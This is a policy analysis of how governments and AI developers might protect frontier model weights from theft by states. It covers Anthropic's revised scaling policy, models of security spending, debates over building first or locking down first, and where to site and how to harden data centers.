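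Anthropic also says when it would do more, and each commitment depends on where its competitors are. If it were clearly ahead with a model that could dramatically speed up research, it would delay development until it could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained. If there were strong evidence that all competitors with such models had contained the risk, it would match them, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor found a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to do so, but would not necessarily delay.

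Cost was the other reason. Anthropic found it could reach ASL-3 alone at reasonable cost but thinks higher levels might be impossible without collective action. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he sees no plausible way to be able to withstand state-backed hackers within about two years except by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or taking a step with a similar effect, such as releasing models only in very limited settings. He doesn't think Anthropic should do either alone.

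Karnofsky also writes that under the old rule, declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have been extremely damaging, because it would have required the company to pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the threshold or that protections were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A government that relies on developers' own estimates of danger should expect similar pressure on those estimates whenever a high one would cost the developers money.

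Some critics reject this account. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another points out that Anthropic's executives have a personal interest in weaker rules because they stand to become very rich. A company that doesn't want to slow down can easily use competition as an excuse.

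In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, side with Anthropic, with reservations. They confirm that the company weakened its promises about future security without lowering its current protections. The end of the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and partly because an escape clause had always made the commitment depend on what competitors did. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes its own argument.

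The change is good evidence that competition limits what a company will promise. It is weaker evidence about what a company will do, since Anthropic later delayed its training by at least six weeks. But six weeks is far less than the years Karnofsky thought state-proof security would take. Anthropic also seems to have earlier fitted its standard to what it could manage. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, it amended the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard, which had previously excluded only those working for a state. Karnofsky writes that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

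### Thieves who respond

Both calculations treat theft rather like bad weather, whose probability doesn't depend on what the victim does. Cordes points out that attackers, unlike nature, are "not passive agents". They see the defenses and change their plans.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds such a thief to Gordon and Loeb's model, borrowing from a Cold War model first posed at RAND around 1951. The defender chooses its spending first, and the thief then chooses how many times to attack. If each attempt has a chance s of success, then y attempts have a chance 1 − (1 − s)^y of at least one success. The thief keeps trying as long as another attempt adds more to his expected gain than it costs. If s is low enough, even the first attempt isn't worthwhile, so he doesn't attack.

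Their illustration starts with a 75 percent chance of success per attempt, which falls to 0.75/(z + 1) when the defender spends z. If the units are billions of dollars, the thief gains $10 billion from a success, the defender loses $10 billion, and each attempt costs the thief $1 billion, which is also the budget RAND assigns to a leading state's top-priority operation. Under Gordon and Loeb's formula, which allows for only one attack, the defender should spend about $1.7 billion. If the thief responds to the defender's spending, the best amount is about $6.9 billion, four times as much, because the chance per attempt then drops below about 9.5 percent and the thief gives up.

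The best amount can also change abruptly. If the defender would lose only $5 billion and nothing else changes, it should spend nothing, because deterring the thief costs more than the loss, and spending less barely helps against someone who can try again. Some spending becomes worthwhile once the loss passes about $6.4 billion. The best amount is only about $1.3 billion at a loss of $7.4 billion, but it reaches the full $6.9 billion at a loss of about $7.5 billion. If a company and a country value the same model differently, one could therefore spend nothing and the other nearly $7 billion. Ebel and Mitra found discontinuous jumps in the best amount when they varied the system's initial vulnerability.

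Cheaper attacks make deterrence more expensive. If AI cut the cost of an attempt from $1 billion to $100 million, the defender would have to spend about $74 billion to deter the thief. With $10 billion at stake, the optimal spending in the model would again be zero. Spending nothing would still be a mistake. Even a developer that can't deter a leading state can stop criminals and weaker states with cheaper measures. It can also make a successful theft worth less by slowing the copying until the AI model is out of date. And attempts are not independent in practice, since a thief who fails may alert the developer and lose that way in.

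Bono adds another reason why defenses might fall short. In his model, attackers use AI to strengthen their attacks and to find ways around defenses. The more a defender has built, the more an attacker gains by getting around it, so more spending by the defender can lead the attacker to spend more too. He also doubts that a state will give up on a target it values highly. Good detection may force it to abandon complicated operations, but it will probably switch to simpler ones that are harder to connect with each other. A government therefore can't set the right budget once and for all.

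### Chances that nobody can measure

The other weakness is that nobody knows p, and the exposure of today's developers gives only a rough idea of it. In the calculation in months, the answer changes within the plausible range of p. Extra security shortens the country's expected lead by nearly a month if the chance of theft is 20 percent, but lengthens it by about two months if the chance is 80 percent.

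A government only has to decide whether the chance of theft is above or below 39 percent. It can split this into whether a leading state will make theft a top priority this year and whether the attempt would succeed. If an attempt would succeed 70 percent of the time, the government should accept the six-week delay when it thinks the chance of a serious attempt is above about 55 percent. Intelligence agencies may have useful evidence about this that developers lack.

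The calculation in dollars is less sensitive to the chance of theft. If a theft would cost the country $40 billion, the best amount to spend is about $0.9 billion when the starting chance is 10 percent and $3.7 billion when it is 90 percent, so a ninefold increase in the chance raises the budget only about fourfold.

The weak point of this calculation is how much protection a dollar buys, which nobody has measured for attacks by leading states. At the effectiveness in the original example, the country should spend $2.66 billion. At a tenth of that effectiveness, it should spend $5 billion, because protection costs more but is still worth buying. At a fortieth, it should spend nothing. The best budget rises and then falls to zero as protection gets more expensive, so a wrong estimate of effectiveness can lead to the wrong policy. A government could learn more from paying skilled testers to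 attack a protected site than from refining its estimate of the loss.

The total also doesn't determine what to buy. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting weights, especially by limiting outbound data, may have taken effort away from less exciting improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. He still considers weight security extremely important, but he is no longer sure that it should come first. This view is reasonable for a company that could not stop a leading state from stealing them anyway, but it is less persuasive for a government, which cares more about the weights than the company does.

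### What a nuclear-weapons program spends

Since the models give such a wide range, a useful comparison is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains American nuclear warheads and has guarded valuable secrets for decades. The NNSA requested $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $27.44 billion for weapons activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The agency's head, Williams (2026), told a House committee that those activities include physical security, secure transportation, and information technology and cybersecurity.

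Information technology and cybersecurity would get $935 million, up 36 percent, according to Legis1. That is about 3.4 percent of the weapons budget. The $935 million includes ordinary computing, so it overstates the spending on protecting information. But it leaves out site guards and secure transport, so the share for security as a whole could well be higher.

No comparable figure is public for frontier AI developers, so this is a rough estimate. If Anthropic is moving about 150 employees to security and other safety work, and each costs $1 million a year, the total is $150 million a year, or 1.8 percent of what a one-gigawatt site costs. That total includes people who work on things other than security and leaves out equipment and the staff the company already had, so the true share could be higher or lower than the nuclear program's.

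Applied to AI, 3.4 percent would be about $290 million a year for a one-gigawatt site. For the five companies' planned capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026, it would be about $28 billion. That is roughly ten times the country's best amount in the example, and closer to Nevo's estimate that full-scale SL5 data centers would need tens of billions of dollars. But much of the $828 billion will go to sites that never hold frontier weights, and protecting those sites as carefully as a warhead plant would waste most of the money.

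The nuclear comparison is also imperfect. Warhead designs keep their value far longer than models do, which is a reason to spend a smaller share on security for AI. But the government that pays to guard the warheads would also suffer from their theft, and no competitor gains when security slows its work. An AI developer would bear only part of the loss from a theft, and its competitors gain when it slows down, so its own security budget is a poor guide to how much the country should want it to spend.

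## Decide whether to build first or secure first

A government that has settled on a security budget still has to decide when to spend it. Doing security work before construction delays the first chips, but doing it afterwards may achieve less because some protections are hard to add to a finished building. Some people would build as fast as possible and deal with theft later. Others would secure the developers before expanding further. A compromise is to keep building while preparing strong protection that developers can switch on quickly. Some critics think the race is a mistake and would rather slow down.

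### Build first

The Trump administration made speed the theme of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan opens with the president's statement that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The administration argued that stagnant energy capacity was holding the country back while China rapidly built out its grid, and it proposed faster permits, a stronger grid and more trained workers.

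David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar", told a technology conference in June 2025 that only China could compete with the United States in talent, power and chips, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. A year later he said the American lead was only six to nine months, so "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was arguing against a regulator that would approve AI models the way the government approves medicines.

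Sacks found new evidence for his case against AI regulation in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 placed above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one widely used text ranking. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that the heads of AI companies were making a similar argument, that they couldn't slow down for fear of China catching up.

Counting lead-months gives this view some support. If security work delayed every American developer by a month and nobody made up the time, the United States would lose 12 lead-months over a year. A country with a six-month lead loses 18 to a single theft, so security would have to cut the chance of that theft by 67 percentage points to make up for the delay. But if a thief stays inside for a year and copies each new model, the country loses 72 lead-months, and a cut of 17 points is enough. Sacks's argument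 is therefore a good one only if thieves don't keep their access.

Building quickly at home can also help security. The Institute for Progress's *Special Compute Zones* points out that Middle Eastern governments are courting AI companies with cheap power and investment. If the most advanced sites are in America, the US government can use its intelligence and security agencies to protect them. A rule that delays American sites could therefore push frontier model weights to countries where those agencies can do less to protect them.

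The administration's plan also addresses theft by including high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. Those that run models on the government's most sensitive data must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors," as MeriTalk quotes the plan. This protects only the government's copy of a model's weights. If a commercial site holds the same weights behind weaker defenses, a thief will target that site instead.

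Other critics think the build-first view puts too much weight on leading at the frontier. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that a country gains power by using AI throughout its economy and earning public trust, and that China may already be years ahead in putting AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. If that is right, a few months' delay at the frontier does less harm than Sacks thinks. A stolen model would also do the country less harm, so the argument weakens the case for building quickly more than it strengthens the case for security.

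### Lock down first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite case in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He accepts that strict security might slow a developer by 10 percent. But if every developer accepted the same slowdown, the United States would keep an advantage that grows at 90 percent of full speed. He thinks that is clearly better than letting China steal everything at once and keeping no advantage.

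Aschenbrenner also argues against delaying security because he expects the government to eventually demand protection against leading states, perhaps when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) is close. Imposing that protection all at once would disrupt research far more than raising security step by step. Protecting model weights that well takes years, because it needs new hardware and differently designed clusters. A developer that finished the critical model without that protection would have to either continue and risk China stealing it, or stop and risk losing the lead.

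His comparison of 90 percent with zero is too stark. Developers' security is still weak, yet Chinese models remain about six and a half months behind. A 10 percent slowdown would also lose about 1.2 months of progress a year, so a rival working at full speed would close that gap in a little over five years. The slowdown may be worth accepting for the few years when the lead matters most, but ten years of it would need a separate justification.

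Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that the United States has nothing to gain from hurrying yet: "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose." After interviewing more than 100 specialists and touring a data center with former special forces operators, they concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer. They worry that China will watch until an American company is close to superintelligence, then steal what it needs, sabotage the company's work and let Chinese companies finish the job.

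The risk of sabotage is another reason not to build first. One operator described a strike, costing under $20,000, on a key component of a site that had cost about $2 billion. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. A country that builds quickly and carelessly therefore creates many expensive targets.

Outsiders can check little of this, because much of the evidence is anonymous or redacted. Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the claims about its security appeared outdated. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, agreed with the general picture, telling TIME that criminal gangs had already hacked their way to Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. The United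 States still has a lead that it could lose. That lead doesn't refute the Harrises, since a shortage of chips might keep China behind even with stolen methods.

Locking down also has a drawback that its supporters tend to leave out. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow research on AI safety as well as on AI capabilities. Another forum essay, *Against Aschenbrenner*, objects that treating AI as a matter of national survival helps cause the dangerous race Aschenbrenner describes.

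Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI could do complex knowledge work as well as people by 2027. That objection looks weaker now that METR has found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

### Build now and prepare to lock down

In the 2025 essay on security spending, Nevo proposes developing strong protection before deciding whether to use it. Government and industry would create the tools for SL5 now, and developers would use them only if their models became important enough. Nevo calls this optionality. The tools wouldn't slow AI development by themselves, and the country wouldn't be years away from protecting a model when it needed to.

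Under this plan, the White House would coordinate a two-to-three-year sprint covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and joint operations. The National Security Agency would help companies audit their code, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop ways to replace insecure parts without changing what a program does. Other agencies would share government technology that makes hardware harder to tamper with, map suppliers, and perhaps stockpile critical components, as the country does with oil. Every three months, government hackers would attack important AI systems as a foreign state might, including with break-ins and an insider's passwords.

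A study would first work out what an SL5 data center requires and whether any existing sites are worth converting. The government would then pay for small pilot sites that run models but don't do the long first stage of training. Engineers could test equipment there and train staff, and agencies could use the sites for sensitive work. The pilots would also protect a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. Full-scale sites, which the government would own and run with private partners, would follow if the pilots succeeded.

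The weakness of this plan is the time it takes to switch protection on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months from the decision. Six months is nearly the whole American lead. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that models can complete would also triple in that time. A developer that waited for a dangerous model before switching to SL5 would leave that model exposed during the months when it was most worth stealing.

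So someone has to decide in advance what will trigger the switch. Developers have a reason to delay, since the first to switch would lose sales. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present path, developers probably won't reach SL5 before AI automates AI research. Without a trigger that binds all developers, they could pay for the option to switch and never use it.

### Guard the weights above all

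Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wants to narrow the task of securing AI. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he uses "security doomer" to mean someone who thinks developers can't keep leading states out, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes this view seriously, saying that no company can accept a measure that halves its speed or drives its researchers to a competitor, and that most algorithmic secrets are too costly to protect.

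Brundage would focus on protecting the model weights. He would let only approved kinds of data through a data center's cables, in limited daily amounts, and require several people to agree to any transfer of weights. He compares weights to the master keys behind internet encryption. Those keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while people worldwide rely on them. The aim is to make stealing a model cost more than building one.

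He also answers the fear that a secure company will fall behind. Governments and charities could pay for chips that keep weights encrypted, test them thoroughly, and publish designs that any developer could use to give its staff access to a model but not to its weights. This would lower each company's share of the cost.

Aschenbrenner would disagree about what to protect. He wrote in Situational Awareness that defending algorithmic secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as many chips, and that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, so a company could vet and watch them. His figure assumes that American methods, if protected, would get years ahead. At the past rate of improvement, a lead of six and a half months is worth only about 1.8 times as many chips. Protecting methods still has value, particularly if one breakthrough changes how everyone trains models, but weights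 look like the better place to start.

### Slow down

Supporters of a race to superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both and argues that they are reasons not to race. Under these assumptions, espionage gives the United States a dilemma. If China can steal the results, it keeps pace and the United States gains nothing from an expensive race. If American security is good enough to prevent theft, China faces a permanent threat to its survival and may attack the data centers before the project is finished.

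Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security could make such an attack easier because it concentrates the work. The SL5 draft has this problem too, since each enclave must fit in a single building. They also think hiding the project would fail because China could notice its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.

They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if they expected the other to. In the simple game they use to illustrate this, two countries that hold back get 10 points each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. But that threshold depends heavily on how much worse a race is than mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead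 of 10, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. If racing alone scored higher than mutual restraint, as supporters of a race believe, holding back would never be the better choice.

That is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize verification, meaning ways for each country to check that the other is keeping its word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* and add that winning the race may not bring domination. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. But verification conflicts with security, because inspectors need access to sites that strong security would close to them.

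The dilemma is less severe for today's AI. A single theft shortens the builder's lead by about three months, which isn't enough for the thief to keep pace, so protection that only slows copying is still useful. A rival has reason to attack only if it expects the builder to gain a sudden and decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that if AI improves gradually, other countries could keep up militarily, and a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is strong against a crash program for superintelligence but much weaker against guarding the weights of commercial models.

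### What can wait and what cannot

Some protections can wait until after a data center is built, but others are hard to add later, and the choice between building first and securing first matters most for those. Harris and Harris go further, insisting that security can't be added afterwards, and Edouard Harris told Perrigo that the country could end up with dozens of sites that are "essentially stranded assets." But they also recommend paying for retrofits, and they say that cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the strike they describe.

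| Protection | Can a developer add it after a site opens? | What makes it easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-software lists and two-person sign-off | Yes | They mostly need new software and staff rules |
| Guards, fences and simple defenses against sabotage | Yes | They need little change to the building |
| Outbound limit on data | Usually | It is simple if the weights are behind one boundary, and hard if they are spread across the site |
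| Staff vetting | Yes, but slowly | Checks take time, and many researchers are foreign citizens |
| Chips that keep weights encrypted | When the chips are next replaced | Chipmakers need years of notice |
| Equipment from trusted suppliers | Partly | Many parts have waits of several years |
| A shielded building with room for an enclave | With great difficulty | Walls, floors, pipes and power lines all have to fit the design |

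Suppliers are the least obvious problem. Most servers contain a small controller that monitors temperature and power, keeps running when the server is off, and can read the code underneath the operating system, so an attacker who controls it has privileged access to the machine. Harris and Harris say that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of these controllers, and they want a simple American replacement. The controllers in Nvidia's recent Blackwell systems are modular, so owners could probably swap them later. Transformers are harder to replace, because the vast majority of substations contain Chinese-made parts and moving production to America or its allies would take years.

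Chips wear out or become outdated, so a company that buys chips without strong encryption features today will probably replace them within three to seven years and can choose better ones then. Buildings last much longer, so the building's shell most needs to be right from the start.

Suppose that designing a one-gigawatt site so it could later meet SL5 delays its opening by two months, and that converting an ordinary site would shut it for six. Using the earlier estimate of delay costs, the two months cost about $900 million and the six months about $2.7 billion. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of needing SL5 at that site is above one in three. A company that could convert the site one hall at a time would lose less, so the chance would have to be higher to justify preparing. Nobody has published figures for either delay, which is a good reason to start with Nevo's feasibility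 study and pilots.

Harris and Harris would begin even smaller, with a single AI chip or a group of eight. Testers would attack the equipment, and engineers would fix the flaws before building anything larger. The country could do this while it builds ordinary sites, so it wouldn't have to choose between building and securing. For most of the list, preparing now and switching on later is better than either extreme, as long as the designers of future training sites leave room for the shielding.

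### Whether security makes the race worse

Protecting models better could perversely give rivals more reason to hurry. If the loser can quickly steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. Strong security makes the winner's advantage last longer.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models how a commercial prize affects the speed of three AI developers in one country. They race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts in every field, and each decides how much of its computing to spend on making models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, but all three share the risk of a catastrophe. If they spend half their computing on this research, as Gan assumes, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent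 chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint profit would stretch the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

The model's results depend heavily on the prize's share of what the companies have at stake, which starts at half. If that share rises to three-quarters, they put 95 percent of their computing into research and the risk reaches 81 percent. If it falls to a quarter, they put in about 8 percent and the risk drops to 49 percent. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Widespread theft is a little like publication, so the model suggests that leaks could also slow a race.

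Gan's numbers are much less certain than the direction of the result. He takes the 75 percent from another group's worked example, and when he lowers it to 25 percent, the contest for the prize explains less of the extra risk. He also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see published findings too. Unlike a company that publishes, a thief keeps its own findings secret, so theft gives a rival one country's work without giving that country anything in return.

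Gan's result also gives a reason to treat weights and methods differently. American companies don't normally get each other's weights, so hiding weights from China has little effect on competition among those companies. Keeping methods secret does affect it, because ideas now move between companies when people change jobs. If developers stopped ideas from spreading this way, a head start would last longer and each developer would have more reason to race. Concentrating on protecting weights, as Brundage recommends, avoids most of this problem.

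Between countries, the strongest case for security is that it might preserve a lead that gives time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that a lead of one to two years gives a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, while one to two months leaves none. Theft can reduce a lead of years to one of months. But a lead helps only if whoever holds it is willing to give it up by slowing down to work on safety.

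From 2020 to 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 war games, described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), in which players took the parts of the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Late in a game, theft was often decisive when one side led in research and the other in hacking, and the race could change very quickly afterwards. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly offered players the chance to delay their most advanced AI for safety reasons, and no team took it.

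These games support both halves of Katzke and Futerman's dilemma, but they are weak evidence about what governments would do. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators. The rules reward players for hacking power, dice decide whether the finished AI is safe, and the designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. At least one real company, Anthropic, has behaved better than the players by giving up six weeks.

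A longer lead over China also doesn't ease competition between American companies. In Gan's model, if one developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets about 27 percent of the safety benefit the rule would bring. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, calls for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. A government that pays for security to gain time for safety work would have to make all its developers slow down together.

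## Choose which facilities to harden and where to put them

Shielding is hard to add to a finished building, so a government needs to know before construction which sites will require it. Most sites won't, because they will never hold weights that a leading state would want. Splitting the security budget equally among all sites would leave the few valuable ones exposed.

### Sort sites by what they hold

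A developer must first list every place that holds its weights. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that researchers still kept some on their own computers and laptops, though she expected companies to confine them to data centers. The list grows once a model is on sale. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic partners with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and uses several kinds of chip, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or building that holds them.

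Suppose 20 sites hold the same model. The chance of a theft is 1 percent a year at 19 of them and 20 percent at the other, a rented hall. The chance that a thief gets the model from at least one site in a year is about 34 percent. Eliminating the risk at the 19 safer sites would lower it to 20 percent. Bringing the rented hall up to their standard would lower it to 18 percent, almost certainly for less money. Removing the model from the hall would lower it slightly more.

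The loss from a theft also depends on the model's age. With a lead of six and a half months, a theft loses about 21 lead-months if it happens on the day of release, 10 if it happens two months later and 3 if it happens after four months. A developer could therefore run its newest model only at its best-guarded sites and run older ones in rented or foreign buildings. This rule works well when the threat is a rival state that is close behind, but less well for a model that could help terrorists build a weapon, because such a model stays dangerous long after better ones come out.

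| What the site holds | Reasonable protection | What it would prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier models, in training or internal use | SL4 as soon as developers can reach it, in a building with room for an SL5 enclave | Theft before release, and tampering during training | Leaks of methods through staff |
| The newest public models | At least SL3 at a few sites, with encrypted weights and an outbound limit | Theft by criminals, and fast copying by anyone | Distillation, and a patient leading state |
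| Models for military and intelligence work | SL5 for the most sensitive uses, at more than one site | Theft of the weights and of the questions people ask | Work that needs a live connection to outside systems |
| Ordinary computing, and older or openly published models | Good commercial security and backups elsewhere | Ransomware, stolen customer data and long outages | A leading state that wants the customers' data |

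Training sites deserve the most protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) puts them in a separate category because they hold model weights, methods and training data in one place, which makes them targets for both states and sophisticated insiders. For government sites, staying in operation matters as much as secrecy. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that agencies increasingly rely on AI as the main basis for decisions, so an interruption at the data center could stop vital work.

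For ordinary sites, the US standards agency NIST has published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), that reviews the threats to AI data centers and makes basic recommendations. The draft responds to the AI Action Plan's call for standards for high-security sites, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary. These recommendations are a sensible minimum for every site, but they probably won't stop a leading state from stealing the weights of frontier models.

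### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a site for the most sensitive government uses, designed for SL5. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet reach that level, but it now says developers could build this kind of site with proven technologies. Most of the change is probably because the site would only run finished models, while the draft SL5 standard also has to cover training and research.

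The design starts by dividing the site into separate systems. The computer that receives users' questions doesn't need to hold the weights, and users' identities don't need to be sent to the computers that do. An intruder who takes over the computer that receives questions still has to cross into another system to reach the model.

The crossings are controlled by data diodes, which are hardware that passes data in only one direction. One example is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and just a sensor at the other. An attacker who sends malicious code through an incoming diode gets no reply, so he can't explore the system remotely, and the weights can't leave by that route. But the site also needs an outgoing route to send users answers, and a thief would concentrate on it, so the operator has to control the amount and form of the data that leaves.

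RAND would then use formal verification on the most critical parts, proving mathematically that a design meets its specification in every case, not only in the cases someone tested. It would verify the rules for passing data between the separate systems, because one mistake there could undo the separation. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple designs, so RAND would include as few features as possible and carry the security requirements from the first concept down to the circuits. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise suggests that a simple device built only to guard weights may be easier to verify than an ordinary AI chip. A proof covers only what is in the specification, so it gives no protection against radio emissions or a swapped part if the specification leaves them out.

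RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses. An AI agent that has to browse the web or operate a customer's software could not work there. Repairs would take longer because few people may enter. Fixed software would also leave the site with an older model. At the rate of progress METR has measured, a site that needed four months to approve each new model would always be running one limited to tasks less than half as long as those the best public model could handle.

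These limits are acceptable for an analyst working with secret documents, and the armed forces already use isolated computers in the field. Kobuke, who works in Google's public-sector business, describes a portable machine for the US Air Force that runs without an outside connection and handles work classified up to Secret. It shows that people can work this way, although it is far from an SL5 data center. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the cost of a real site is still unknown.

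### Why inference is easier to isolate than training

A model in use needs to send little data out of its site, so the operator can set a very low outbound limit without users noticing. If a secure site serves 1,000 analysts who each get 200 answers a day, at 3,000 bytes an answer, it sends out 600 megabytes a day. A thief who used all of that capacity would need about 45 years to copy a 10-terabyte model, or 11 years if it were compressed to a quarter of its size.

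Training needs a constant supply of new data and code that someone has to check, while a finished model can run on the same software for months. An inference site can also run with a small crew who never learn how the model was made, so the crew needs fewer of the personal restrictions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for people who know a company's methods.

In today's commercial services, though, inference is often more exposed than training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, explains that weights change constantly during training and stay on tightly controlled machines. Once the model is on sale, the finished weights remain for long periods on someone else's hardware, where other customers' software or a device attached to the wiring may be able to read them.

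Developers could reduce this exposure by using fewer sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in the data center that trained it and perhaps a few others, so that inspectors could monitor all its use. This would also give thieves fewer places to target, but it would reduce capacity and slow service for distant customers.

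### What a home site offers

A site at home gives a government the most control. Its courts and police have authority over the building, it can check staff against its own records, and its armed forces already defend the territory. Builders still look abroad because power at home is scarce and permits are slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The wait for a grid connection alone can reach seven years in Northern Virginia and ten in the Netherlands.

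American developers avoid much of the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, which can save a year or more. This is getting harder as turbine makers sell out, and several states are considering limits on new construction. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, one extra year of delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among ten countries.

For now, the gain from building abroad is small. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the advantage of the Emirates over the United States, before the war with Iran, at about 3.5 percent of a site's lifetime value. That is roughly $350 million for a 100-megawatt site, or $3.5 billion for a gigawatt if the advantage grows in proportion. Suppose a one-gigawatt site holds a model whose theft would cost the country $40 billion and the developer $10 billion, as in the earlier example. The country loses if moving the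 site abroad raises the chance of theft over the site's life by more than about 9 percentage points, but the developer would accept an increase of up to 35 points. A company considering only its own finances could therefore put its best model somewhere its government would rule out.

Building a data center in the United States does not by itself stop remote intrusion, insiders or tampered parts. Ding copied Google's files as an employee in the United States, and Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's systems through software. American substations contain Chinese-made parts, and a cheap strike on a key component could close an American site just as it could a foreign one. A domestic location makes it easier to vet staff, inspect deliveries and post guards, but someone still has to do those things.

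### Sending sites abroad

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the main risks of foreign sites. Spies or insiders may steal weights, sabotage equipment or gain hidden access. The host government may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change its operations, and even a close ally's laws may conflict with American interests. If much American AI comes to depend on sites in one country, that country gains leverage in disputes, and moving the sites would be slow and expensive. Brookings compares this to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips but doubts that AI sites will become as concentrated.

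Physical attack is the remaining risk, and Brookings argues that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a building's safety. It considers which work can go to which country, and on what conditions, rather than rejecting foreign sites. The paper is the first from a nine-month project that Google's charity, Google.org, is funding, and it doesn't estimate how likely any of the risks are.

Where a facility should go depends largely on the work it does. Training can happen almost anywhere, so developers have reason to move it abroad only for power, money or permits. Since an unreleased model is the most valuable thing to steal, it should stay at home unless there is no power for it there. Brookings says inference benefits from being close to users, because answers arrive sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the delay from distance hardly matters for most uses today but expect that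 to change with robots, self-driving cars and live translation. They add that many countries' privacy laws require some work to stay within their borders. If they are right about the delay, a developer can keep its newest model at a few home sites for now and send older ones abroad.

Better chips could loosen this rule. Nvidia has published a design in which a developer's model runs on a customer's premises while the developer alone controls the weights, and both can check that nobody has altered the system. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on the same technology, confidential computing, covers protecting both the user's data and the model. Such systems suit a foreign site with a trustworthy owner. They are a weaker defense where the host government might want the model, because it would have unlimited time with the hardware, and Nvidia's security promises for its Blackwell chips exclude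 physical attacks.

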